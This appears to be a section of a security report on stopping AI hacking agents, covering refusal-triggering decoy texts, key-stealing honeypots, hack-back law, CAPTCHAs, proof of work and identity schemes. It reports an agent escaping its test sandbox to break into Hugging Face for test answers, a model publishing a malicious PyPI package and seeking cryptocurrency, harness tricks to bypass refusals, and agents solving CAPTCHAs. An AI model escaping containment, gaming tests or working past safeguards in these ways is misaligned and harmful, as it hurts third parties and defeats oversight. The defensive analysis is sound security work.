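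### Context bombs

One of the seven weaknesses is safety training, because a defender can trigger a model's safeguards to interrupt an attack. Tracebit used this idea in its first context bombs in July 2026. Each was a short text about a subject that models or their providers treat as dangerous or forbidden, stored as the value of a fake secret. Reading the secret raised an alarm, and the text was meant to make the agent stop.

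The refusal can come from the model or from a filter run by its provider. Either way, the harness normally resends the same text in the history on the next turn, so retrying may not help.

According to Cox, many texts that make a model refuse when it reads them alone fail during an attack, when the model has already read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit first screened candidate texts on agents doing routine administrative work in a small simulated cloud account, then tested the best ones in its full test range, which has ten possible attack paths. It mostly avoided texts about hacking, because any agent that finds the fake secret has already shown that it is willing to hack.

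The full test had 152 runs, or about 15 for each model in each condition. Tracebit highlighted one result per model, but used two different measures.

| Model | Measure | No context bomb | With context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gained administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Completed any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Gained administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Completed any attack path | 100% | 13% |
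| Kimi K2.6 | Completed any attack path | 80% | 22% |

Across all five models, the share of runs that gained administrator access fell from 57% to 5%, and the share that completed any attack path fell from 91% to 15%. Some agents did limited damage before they found the text, but the more serious attacks usually required enough exploration for the agent to come across it.

Texts on sensitive biological topics stopped the two Western models, while texts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China stopped the Chinese ones. A defender who doesn't know which model is attacking would need to plant both kinds.

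The undefended environment contained no decoys, so the fake secret itself, apart from the text, could have contributed to the fall from 93% to zero. But it was only one of about 300 resources, and agents in Tracebit's other tests gained administrator access despite touching ordinary canaries. The text is therefore a much more likely explanation.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and that attackers will increasingly run models without them on their own computers. Tracebit didn't test models with their refusals removed. It also reached the Chinese models through Chinese providers, so provider filters may explain part of the effect. An attacker running a downloaded copy of the same model would avoid those filters, even without altering its safety training.

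An attacker who keeps the same model could program the harness to detect a refusal, delete the last reply and continue. The alarm would still go off, because the agent triggers it by reading the secret, however the model responds.

### Capturing the agent's access key

A commenter on Schneier's post suggested that models without guardrails might be easier to talk into revealing their own secrets. AgentTrap shows that some agents running on ordinary commercial models also do this. Its fake page tries to get the agent to reveal its access key, the secret string that lets a harness use a model at the account owner's expense.

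Wang and colleagues captured the key in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%). All nine captures came from two of the eight agents, CAI and PentestAgent. Six were in the DeepSeek V4 Flash runs mentioned earlier, and the other three came from six runs with the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAI revealed its key even though the model had instructions from the harness to check the target's replies for malicious content.

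Three of the agents that kept their keys used Claude models, which recognised the attempt and refused. Another, Strix, ran its attack tools in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) that couldn't reach the key, so the model couldn't have handed it over even if it had followed the page's instructions.

No agent ran on both Claude and DeepSeek, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. But the harness clearly matters, because DeepSeek V4 Flash gave up the key in every run with two harnesses and in none of the nine runs with three others.

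### Running code on the attacker's machine

Mantis's active mode tries to make the agent open a connection that gives the defender control of the machine the agent runs on. With the file-server decoy, this worked in 148 of 150 runs against the 2024 models. The active mode was slightly more reliable than the endless file tree because it requires only one mistake from the agent, whereas a tarpit has to keep the agent occupied turn after turn.

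Two security companies showed in November 2026 that ARTEX has a similar weakness. NebuSec's *ArtexPot* is a set of seven decoys designed to take over the agent that attacks them. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes laboratory tests on an unmodified copy of ARTEX with DeepSeek and GPT-5.6. The first six decoys executed NebuSec's code in 33 of 36 runs, most of them in under three minutes. NebuSec used what it had learned to build the seventh, which worked in all eight runs. A run counted as a success only if the code completed four separate tasks.

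The successful decoys worked without hidden instructions by exploiting ordinary steps in an attack, some of which the model recognised as risky and took anyway. NebuSec also tried eight direct prompt injections. The agent downloaded seven and ran none, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). A model that has learned to ignore orders from its target can evidently still handle the target's files unsafely.

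Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, reached a similar result with GLM-5.3. The agent first asked whether it was looking at a trap and refused to run the code, but later in the same attack it did run the code. Joensen documented only one run, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

The damage could be severe because ARTEX ran the agent's commands in the same container as the operator's model key, database passwords and the key for signing in to the control console. A container is a partly isolated environment on the operator's computer, and neither company showed that its code could escape into the rest of the computer. NebuSec also chose decoys that suited this version of ARTEX, so 33 out of 36 isn't an estimate of how many criminals a defender could catch.

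The remedy is to isolate the agent. David recommends giving each task a disposable sandbox, keeping secrets out of it and restricting its network access. Honest penetration testers need this protection because a malicious server could take over their agents in the same way, but attackers can adopt it just as easily. Joensen names Strix as an open-source tool that already isolates its agent properly, and Strix's sandbox also protected the agent's key from AgentTrap.

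### The law in the United States and the United Kingdom

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally cause damage without authorisation by knowingly sending code. It also covers computers abroad if their use affects US commerce. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but has no exception for victims who defend themselves. In its guidance, the Justice Department tells victims of cyber incidents not to access or damage a system that seems to be involved in an attack. It warns that doing so is probably illegal, whatever the motive, and that the system may belong to another victim.

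If a defender writes code to take control of an attacker's machine, it probably wouldn't help to argue that the attacker's own agent fetched and ran the code. An attacker who steals a file hasn't agreed to let the file's owner search the attacker's computer.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits these traps even more closely. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function in order to access programs or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. A defender who gets the attacker's machine to run something can therefore commit the offence without first connecting to that machine. The Act also prohibits unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer's operation.

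Canada also prohibits unauthorised use of a computer under its Criminal Code and is debating whether companies should have more freedom to respond. In *Canada’s cyber defence dilemma*, Sandle (2026) expects that policymakers will have to decide how far the private sector may go.

These laws make it important to distinguish passive traps from intrusion. The table shows how the US and UK rules apply to the measures in this section.

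| Measure | What happens outside the defender's network | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| False information, or text that triggers a refusal | The agent reads the text and changes course or stops | Low risk, since the defender only controls its own replies |
| A request for the agent's access key | The agent sends a secret to the defender | Unclear for receiving the key; using it to enter an account is probably illegal |
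| Code that takes control of the agent's machine | The defender's code runs on somebody else's computer | Probably illegal without official authority |

Most of this is untested in court, and text written to disable software could raise further legal questions. But a company that only answers requests on its own server is legally much safer than one that runs code on a stranger's machine. NebuSec warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions, and it designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and disconnect without keeping access.

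### The August 2026 memorandum

According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum on August 12 directing the government to authorise vetted private companies to spy on and disrupt suspected criminal hacking groups abroad, under federal oversight.

The memorandum lets a company retaliate only under certain conditions, according to a South Korean news report, 박 (2026), *트럼프, 美기업에 해외 해커 '맞불 공격' 허용*. The company must pass a government review, sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and post a bond of at least $1 million, which it can lose by breaking the rules. It must also get approval in advance for each operation. Operations that could kill or seriously injure someone are prohibited.

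Decoys like ArtexPot don't fit these conditions well, because they act on whoever connects, and the defender usually can't name that person in advance. *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the programme also excludes state-directed hackers, so it probably wouldn't cover strikes on the group behind GTG-1002 or on Storm-0940, even by a company with a contract.

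### Whose machine is it?

Attackers often work through computers they have already broken into, so a defender who attacks the address a connection came from may hit another victim. A trap that works through the agent is better targeted, because the intermediate computer passes it back to wherever the agent's tools are running.

But the tools may be running on a hijacked machine as well. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes an agent, using several OpenAI models, that escaped its environment during a test of its hacking ability. It took full control of a third party's system for running code and used that system to break into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. If Hugging Face's servers had been set up to take over the attacking machine, their code could have ended up on the third party's system, and there would have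 been no criminal operator to punish.

A captured access key may belong to a victim too. The security company Zenity set up honeypots that imitate AI services. Its *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers take over other people's exposed AI services and use them to run attacking agents without the owners' knowledge. A defender who ran up charges on a captured key could leave one of these owners with the bill.

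The operator could also be an honest penetration tester. Joensen points out that a client's outdated internet records may still direct visitors to a server that now belongs to another company. An agent testing everything under the client's name could attack that company by mistake. The company would have good reason to block the agent and complain, but taking over the tester's machine could expose other clients' confidential data.

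### The case for and against striking back

Supporters of striking back point out that private companies own most of the world's online infrastructure but are allowed to use only some of the available defenses. An agent can gain privileged access within hours, and its operator may live in a country that won't cooperate with the police. Defenders who gain access to an ARTEX console could also identify other victims in time to warn them, which they can't do with a passive trap.

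Opponents of striking back worry about hitting the wrong system, provoking retaliation and leaving the government unable to control what companies do. A counterattack may also achieve little, since the agent's operator can start a new container and put the next agent in a better sandbox. Criminals who haven't isolated their agents are the most likely to lose control of their machines, but they may not be the most dangerous.

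For most companies, the case against striking back is stronger, because passive traps already provide much of the benefit. In Tracebit's tests of its modified ARTEX, the agent touched a canary in all 59 runs with traps, usually within five minutes. The defender can then lock the agent out without leaving its own network. If the agent has sent its access key, the defender can report the key to the model's provider, which can suspend the account or warn its rightful owner.

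## Do CAPTCHAs still keep agents out?

CAPTCHAs can still slow agents down, but sites can't rely on them to keep agents out. In 2026, the best model in one test solved 90% of familiar puzzles, while the best in another solved under 6% of puzzles that researchers had designed to exploit models' weaknesses. Attackers can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, which limits how much a CAPTCHA can cost an attacker even if no model can solve it.

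### The 2003 definition

In November 1999, the website Slashdot asked its readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 124 votes, with 21,156 to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

*CAPTCHA* (2003), by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defines a CAPTCHA as a program that sets and marks tests that most people pass but current computer programs fail. The paper reports that Yahoo was already using one, asking new users to read a distorted word because bots were opening thousands of free email accounts a minute.

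Under the precise definition of a CAPTCHA, at least a share α of people must pass the test with probability greater than β. Any program that passes with probability greater than η must provide a way to solve a hard AI problem, meaning one that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is difficult.

A CAPTCHA therefore works only until somebody solves the problem behind it. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that most precisely stated and publicised AI problems had eventually been solved. They called this a win-win situation because breaking a CAPTCHA would advance AI, although the website would lose that protection.

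Setting several CAPTCHA puzzles in a row is the nearest equivalent to using longer cryptographic keys against faster computers. If a program passes one puzzle 10% of the time, it passes two in a row only 1% of the time, provided the results are independent. This stops working once programs pass nearly as often as people. A program that passes each puzzle 90% of the time passes three in a row 73% of the time, while people who pass each puzzle 93% of the time pass three in a row only 80% of the time.

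On the other hand, a broken CAPTCHA does less lasting damage than broken encryption. A CAPTCHA only has to work when someone takes it, so the site can replace a broken one, but encrypted files may have to stay secret for years.

### The main kinds

Many websites get their CAPTCHAs from a service such as hCaptcha or Google's reCAPTCHA. When a visitor passes, the service gives the browser a short-lived token, which the website's server checks before accepting the form.

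| Kind | What the service checks | What a failure usually triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Whether the typed characters match the image | A new image |
| Image selection | Whether the visitor picked exactly the right pictures | Another set of pictures |
| Interactive puzzle | Whether clicks, sliders or pieces ended up in the right place or order, and sometimes how the pointer moved | A new puzzle, and eventually a limit on attempts |
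| Invisible scoring | Behaviour and device, including mouse movement, typing and browsing history | Whatever the website chooses, such as a visible puzzle, a further identity check or a refusal |

Invisible scoring isn't a CAPTCHA in the original sense, because von Ahn and colleagues excluded tests whose security depends on secret code or data. It is easier on visitors, though. hCaptcha (2026) says most visitors to sites on its paid plans notice nothing.

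An agent that runs an ordinary browser may look much like a person to an invisible bot detection system. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* reports that Google's invisible reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect OpenAI's browser agent Operator. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five invisible systems and finds significant differences in how well they detect agents. Roundtable sells one of the five, so its results need independent confirmation.

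### Success rates so far

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs worked for about a decade. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 attack on one visual CAPTCHA, and attacks from 2014 and 2016 that worked on many kinds of distorted text. Websites moved on to image selection, but *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* counts *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, a 2024 paper on Google's version, among the work that made this unreliable too. Some services then introduced game-like puzzles that require reasoning as well as recognition.

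Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Open CaptchaWorld*, tested whether general-purpose models using a browser could solve such puzzles. They built 225 puzzles of 20 kinds, including counting dice, clicking icons in order, and a game called Bingo, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line. They left out distorted text and simple image selection because basic programs could already solve those.

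People solved the puzzles 93.3% of the time. The best of nine models, OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and the others solved between 5.0% and 25.0%. Each agent seems to have tried each kind of puzzle only once, so 40.0% probably means 8 out of 20, which is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 64%.

Liu and colleagues, some of whom helped build the original test, report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed one of the 20 kinds of CAPTCHA, selecting animals, every time. They passed another kind, Bingo, 80 to 90% of the time.

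In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues) tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle. The table shows the average success rates of the four strongest.

| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder versions (five kinds) | Way of answering also checked (eight kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
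| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

On a plain page, the first three models read distorted text correctly every time. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and even Opus 4.6 managed it only 55.5% of the time.

The last column adds checks on how the agent reached its answer. For example, a slider has to move along a continuous path, and clicks can't all land in positions that are too similar relative to their targets. With these checks, Opus 4.6's success rate on the slider puzzle fell from 98% to 10%.

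That looks promising for defenders, but Song and colleagues didn't test any people, so it's unclear how many real visitors would fail the same checks. The result also depends partly on the harness that turns the model's decisions into pointer movements, and an attacker can change that harness.

Better software around a model can also help it find the right answer. In *CaptchaAgent* (2026), by Sun, Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 46.8% of the *Open CaptchaWorld* puzzles with a specially designed harness and 25.0% as an ordinary browser agent. The size of the gain is uncertain. Sun and colleagues describe the 25.0% as their own result, but their scores and costs for the ordinary agent are identical to those Luo and colleagues published in 2025.

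Purpose-built solvers can do better. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, October 2026) quotes a paper on a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters. The solver passed 85.4% of the time across 16 classes of image. In a simulated year, the CAPTCHA's operator changed the images every month to defeat the solver, but it recovered each time.

### A model that ran out of time

These figures don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, but there is a detailed record of how Claude Mythos 5, a newer model than Opus 4.6, dealt with CAPTCHAs on real websites. The model was taking a hacking test that should have been isolated from the internet, but a configuration error left it connected. According to Anthropic, the model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and needed an account to do so.

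InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model read a distorted word correctly but had trouble with hCaptcha puzzles that required picking the odd animal out, and spent a long time comparing two nearly identical crocodiles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the model rechecked its conclusions for so long that the challenge expired.

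InternetUA reports that a website kept refusing an AI agent even after the agent had learned to pass the image tests. The agent reasoned for more than two minutes, and by then its digital pass had expired. It got through once it made its decisions faster.

The CAPTCHA stumped the model, as *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported, but only for a while. The model then registered its account and published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed.

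A time limit can therefore delay a model that can solve the puzzle. Laboratory solve rates may also be too high, since Song and colleagues allowed up to 20 minutes per puzzle. But a website can't shorten its limit much without excluding slower people, and a faster model would have less trouble with the limit. The delay might have been more useful if the website had raised an alarm after a long series of expired attempts.

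### Puzzles designed around models' weaknesses

Liu and colleagues looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, rather than making old puzzles harder. Their 27 new kinds of puzzle include counting holes, folding a flat pattern into a box, and recognising a shape from the way it moves. People passed 98.8% of the time and took 31 seconds on average. The best of six models, GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to maximum, passed 5.9% of the time.

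More reasoning made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.2% at its highest. Agents often looked at the right part of the puzzle but then took the wrong kind of action. In one jigsaw, the agent submitted its answer without dragging any pieces.

Liu and colleagues kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash had passed less than 30% of the trial versions, which partly explains why that model scored so low in the final test. The other five models scored between 0.9% and 5.9%, so the puzzles were hard for them too. But similar models may share many weaknesses, so the selection may also have lowered the other models' scores.

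Automated attacks on these puzzles could still be cheap, although Liu and colleagues conclude that they would be financially ruinous. Gemini 3 Flash's run cost only $6.50, and its results fit 14 passes on the full set of 519 puzzles, or about 46 cents per pass. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122, and its results fit 8 passes on a smaller set of 135 puzzles, or about $390 per pass. An attacker could use the cheaper model and keep trying, so these puzzles also need a strict limit on attempts.

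It's hard to say how long these CAPTCHAs will keep working. Distorted text was useful for about a decade, but models had largely mastered the Bingo puzzle within nine months of the *Open CaptchaWorld* test. Liu and colleagues' software can generate an almost unlimited number of new puzzles, which prevents a model from memorising the answers but won't help much once models have learned the underlying skill.

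Sun and colleagues found that their agent still struggled with exact counting, precise positioning and clicking in order, but that adding more objects to a picture was unlikely to keep agents out for long. They recommend varying a puzzle's rules as well as its appearance, and withdrawing each kind of puzzle once agents start to pass it.

### Paying people to solve them

An attacker whose model can't pass a CAPTCHA can pay a person to solve it. *Problems*, a web page on ways to prove that a user is human, quotes an industry study describing services that combine AI with paid human solvers. The price of such a service limits what a CAPTCHA costs an attacker, however badly models do at solving it.

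The total cost is the price per solve multiplied by the number of steps that require a CAPTCHA. The table uses a round, illustrative price of $3 per thousand solves, or 0.3 cents each, and the results scale with it.

| Attack | CAPTCHAs to solve | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, with five gated steps | 5 | 1.5 cents |
| The same attack on 10,000 organisations | 50,000 | $150 |
| An hour of password guessing at 2,900 attempts a minute, with a CAPTCHA for each | 174,000 | $522 |

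For a targeted attack, the cost is negligible. In Tracebit's tests, the model alone cost roughly $3 per run even without the extra traps.

Password guessing is different because each guess requires solving another CAPTCHA. The table uses the rate Microsoft saw in the ConnectWise incident. At 31 seconds per puzzle, matching that rate would take about 1,500 people working at once, which could be a bigger obstacle than the $522. A CAPTCHA therefore helps most against bulk guessing, where a tarpit helps least. hCaptcha similarly argues for its own product, saying that CAPTCHAs reduce the total volume of attacks by making them slower and more expensive.

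Puzzles that only models fail don't remove this limit, because an attacker can hire a person for much less than the 46 cents per solve that Gemini 3 Flash would cost. A puzzle that took three times as long might triple the price of a human solve, but that would still be under one cent at the assumed rate. Every legitimate visitor would also have to spend the extra time, and some people with disabilities couldn't pass at all.

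An agent needs money to hire solvers. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account. It didn't succeed, but it found a free email provider instead. A criminal operator could avoid this problem by giving the agent an account with a solving service.

### What a CAPTCHA can guard

CAPTCHAs are best suited to pages that people use and programs normally don't, such as sign-up, login and checkout pages. Song and colleagues note that a website may show one only when a visitor's traffic resembles a crawler's, which spares most people the puzzle. The server has to check the digital pass before carrying out the request, or an agent could skip the page and send the request directly.

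A CAPTCHA can't guard a service meant for machines, because it would block the legitimate programs too. More companies are now building such services. Fortune (2026) reports that about a quarter of developers design their APIs mainly for agents, and that over half of them consider unauthorised agent access a security concern. Companies including Visa, Stripe and Coinbase have launched command-line tools for agents.

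Much of an intrusion also happens where there is no web page to show a CAPTCHA on. The intruder at the internet provider, for example, worked through database and server connections, which don't normally involve a web form. Ordinary software uses the same connections, so any gate there must require something a program can supply, such as a cryptographic key or the result of a computation.

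## Can a site demand computation, payment or identity instead?

A site can demand any of the three, but someone who wants to break into one particular organisation can usually meet the demand. A computational puzzle takes an attacker almost no computing power to solve, though it does block badly written crawlers. Payments and per-visitor request limits matter more when an attack needs millions of requests. An attacking agent can't forge a well-protected digital identity, but its operator may be able to steal or rent one.

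### A puzzle for the computer

Proof of work makes a client spend computing time before a server handles its request. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992 to discourage junk email. Adam Back came up with the idea independently, and his *hash cash postage implementation* (1997) announced a program that became known as Hashcash.

The puzzle relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length that looks random. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values (0 to 9 and a to f). On a website, the exchange goes like this:

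1. The server sends the client a challenge, which is a string of characters.
2. The client adds a number to the end, computes the hash and checks whether it starts with k zeros. If it doesn't, the client tries another number.
3. The client sends back the first number that works.
4. The server computes that one hash and counts the zeros.

A digit is zero one time in 16, so each try produces the required k zeros with probability 1/16ᵏ, and the client needs 16ᵏ tries on average. Requiring one more zero multiplies the client's average work by 16 without adding to the server's. About 5% of clients need more than three times the average number of tries.

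An email sender can't wait for a challenge from the recipient, so Hashcash built the puzzle from details such as the recipient's address and the date. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) also describes a version in which a live server chooses the challenge, so nobody can stockpile answers in advance, and the server can make its puzzles harder when it is busy.

Anubis brought the idea to ordinary websites in January 2025. Its developer, Xe Iaso, was tired of AI companies' crawlers overloading a server that held source code. Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the program sits in front of a website and gives a signed pass to each visitor whose browser solves the puzzle. The browser sends the pass with every request for a week, then has to solve a new puzzle. People had downloaded Anubis nearly 200,000 times by July 2025, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet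 From AI Bot Scrapers*. Its users included UNESCO and the open-source projects GNOME and FFmpeg.

### What the puzzle costs

In August 2025, Ormandy (*Anubis*) found that the default setting was k = 4, which takes 65,536 hashes on average. Ormandy measured about 2.1 million hashes a second on the smallest kind of cloud server, which Google offers free. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) assumes 50 million a second for a fast program on an ordinary computer. Phones are much slower when they run the puzzle in a browser. The forum user semiquaver reported about 100,000 a second on an iPhone 17, and other users got similar speeds on older iPhones.

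| Who solves the puzzle | Hashes per second | One puzzle | A million puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, in the browser | 100,000 | 0.66 seconds | 7.6 days |
| Small cloud server | 2.1 million | 0.03 seconds | 8.7 hours |
| Ordinary computer, fast program | 50 million | 0.001 seconds | 22 minutes |

An attacker who keeps the pass can make a million requests after solving only one puzzle. If the site set a new puzzle for every request, the small server would need 8.7 hours to solve them all, which would cost about 9 cents at an illustrative price of one cent an hour. Ormandy did a similar calculation for crawlers, using Anubis's 11,508 GitHub stars as a guess at the number of websites running it. The small server could earn a week's pass to all of them in about six minutes.

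Harder puzzles don't help much. At k = 6 the work is 256 times greater, so a million puzzles would cost the attacker about $22, but the phone's owner would wait nearly three minutes for a single page. On an FFmpeg site, semiquaver had roughly that wait, then spent about ten minutes with an AI's help making a solver for the same phone that computed over 200 million hashes a second. At that speed, the average k = 6 puzzle takes less than a tenth of a second.

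The gap between a browser and a specialised program is therefore about 2,000 to 1 on one device. Puzzles that need a lot of memory can narrow it, because computers differ less in memory speed than in processor speed. In September 2026, Iaso announced an optional puzzle of this kind in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*. Even if it removed the gap, each puzzle would require only as much computation from an attacker as from an ordinary visitor, and visitors won't put up with much.

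### The same argument about email

Laurie and Clayton made this objection to proof of work for email in 2004. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, they calculated in two ways how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam.

The first was economic. A spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run, and advertisers could afford to pay 0.1 cents per message. To make spam unprofitable, the puzzle had to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day, so each one had to take 86,400 seconds / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds.

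The second calculation assumed that spammers would use hijacked computers. If they controlled a million, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each computer to 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds.

The limits would leave plenty of room for the average computer, which sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, but some people send far more, many of them in short bursts. Laurie and Clayton used records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider to estimate that the limits would hinder 5 to 13% of legitimate senders.

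Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that proof of work could succeed if it took a sender's reputation into account. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* discusses their paper and repeats the objection about hijacked machines. Anubis has since taken a similar approach. The settings in Techaro's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers* give mildly suspicious visitors a very light check and moderately suspicious ones a puzzle with two zeros, which takes only 256 tries on average.

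### Why operators use it anyway

Operators of busy sites mostly want to keep their servers running, so they don't need to stop every bot. Many crawlers can't run the puzzle page's JavaScript, so they fail however easy the puzzle is. Iaso, in *My responses to The Register*, argues that Anubis raises crawlers' costs even with the proof of work switched off, because their owners have to run full browsers. After one site installed Anubis, the load fell so sharply that the operators thought they had accidentally taken the site offline.

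Kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, shows how long this can last. About a week after the site installed Anubis, its administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev, wrote as monsieuricon that the tool had reduced the load "dramatically". By 2026 crawlers were solving puzzles with k = 5. Posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, he said that Anubis and an analysis of odd-looking requests together still weeded out about 45% of requests. Pinggy's *AI crawlers cost more CPU than real traffic* gives another of his estimates, in which 66% of requests stopped at the challenge, 33% solved it and got through, and about 2% of all traffic was human.

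The gate removes a lot of traffic, but most of what gets through is still automated. In September, Willison (2026) quoted Ryabitsev as saying that 14 processor cores were only preparing pages for crawlers. Neither of his estimates separates the effect of the calculation from the effect of requiring JavaScript, and the JavaScript requirement may well account for most of the reduction.

An attacking agent is more capable than a careless crawler. When Anubis blocked an AI assistant that Zakaria had asked to read a discussion on kernel.org, the assistant wrote a program that got through. The gate may still stop a ready-made scanner that the agent launches, but only until the agent solves the puzzle and gives the scanner the result. Even if each of the 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute in the ConnectWise incident had required a new k = 4 puzzle, two of Ormandy's small servers could have solved them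 all. Solving a CAPTCHA for each attempt would have taken about 1,500 people.

### Rate limits and rotating addresses

A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. If a site allows L requests a minute from each internet address, an attacker with m addresses can make L × m. Attackers get more addresses by renting them or by sending traffic through hijacked home devices.

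Back warned in 2002 that an attacker with many machines could defeat limits of this kind. This has since happened to many websites. A reader's comment on the news site LWN (2025) describes a ten-line script that blocked the busiest addresses but stopped working once each address made only a few requests. According to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*, blocking single addresses worked at kernel.org until the crawlers spread over whole networks, and blocking networks worked until the crawlers moved to millions of home and mobile connections. A message on the Sourceware mailing list, *scraperbot protection*, points out that blocking home addresses also blocks real users.

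Proof of work and rate limits are more useful together. Commenters in the forum discussion that semiquaver joined say that Anubis ties each pass to an address, so a site can count a visitor's requests and cancel the pass if they look automated. The attacker then needs a new address and has to solve a new puzzle. If each address lasts for five requests, a million requests take 200,000 addresses and as many puzzles. The small server can solve the puzzles in less than two hours, so nearly all of the attacker's cost is for addresses.

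A defender can also count attempts against something the attacker can't change, such as the targeted account. When an attacker guesses one employee's password from a thousand addresses, a limit on failed sign-ins per account counts all the guesses together and stops them, as it stopped most of the guesses in the ConnectWise incident. But an attacker can avoid the limit by trying one common password on thousands of accounts, or deliberately trigger it to lock real users out.

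### Charging for access

A site can also charge money. Web standards have long reserved status code 402 for "payment required". In 2025, Coinbase launched a system that lets programs pay this way, and Cloudflare began a trial in which website owners charge crawlers for each page.

Unlike a hash, a payment is useful to the site, and the site can set the price without making phones slower. At 0.1 cents per request, a million requests would cost $1,000, but a break-in that takes 400 requests would cost only 40 cents, which is less than the attacker spends on the model. A payment proves only that somebody had the money, and the attacker may be using a stolen card. But it can leave a trail for investigators, and a new customer who has to register a payment method may be easier to ban than a new address.

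### Three kinds of identity

Identity schemes ask the visitor for something that only an approved party can issue or sign. They differ in what they prove.

| Scheme | What it proves | Whom the site must trust | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The request came from a particular operator's software | The operator, to guard its key and police its users | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing requests in 2025 |
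| Privacy Pass | A recognised party, such as a device maker, vouched for the visitor | The party that vouches and the one that issues the token | Apple has built a version into iPhones and Macs since 2022 |
| Proof of personhood | The holder enrolled as a unique person | Whoever checks people at enrolment | World, the best-known iris-scanning project, had enrolled over ten million people by mid-2025 |

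#### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth lets honest agents prove their identity to websites. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request, including the name of the site and an expiry time. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature, so another program can't impersonate the agent just by copying its name.

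A criminal can leave the signature out, so the scheme keeps attackers away only if the site can recognise unsigned automated traffic and restrict it. A signature also carries no information about the person instructing the agent. The operators of GTG-1002 used a legitimate company's coding agent, and a valid signature would have correctly identified the product without revealing the attack.

#### Anonymous tokens

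Privacy Pass lets a device show that it passed a check without revealing which device it is. In Apple's version, the company confirms that the device is genuine and its account is in good standing, and a separate issuer uses a blind signature to sign a token without seeing it.

In simplified form, the device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m × rᵉ, where e and N are public. The issuer applies its secret exponent d:

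(m × rᵉ)ᵈ ≡ mᵈ × r (mod N)

The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. Because r hid the token, the issuer can't later tell which device it signed that token for.

The token is evidence of a genuine device, but an agent can operate a genuine Mac as easily as a person can. If the issuer limits how many tokens each device or account receives, an attacker who needs many tokens has to obtain many devices or accounts.

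#### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is meant to give each person exactly one credential, so that nobody can pose as many people. Proposals rely on government documents, in-person meetings or biometrics. World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, photographs people's irises and checks that they haven't enrolled before.

The credential doesn't have to reveal the holder's name. It can combine a secret with the website's name to produce a code that stays the same on one site and differs on every other. The site can then enforce one account per person, but two sites can't compare their records to track someone. The scheme shows that a person once enrolled, perhaps years ago, but not that the same person, or any person, is making the request now.

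### What a better model changes

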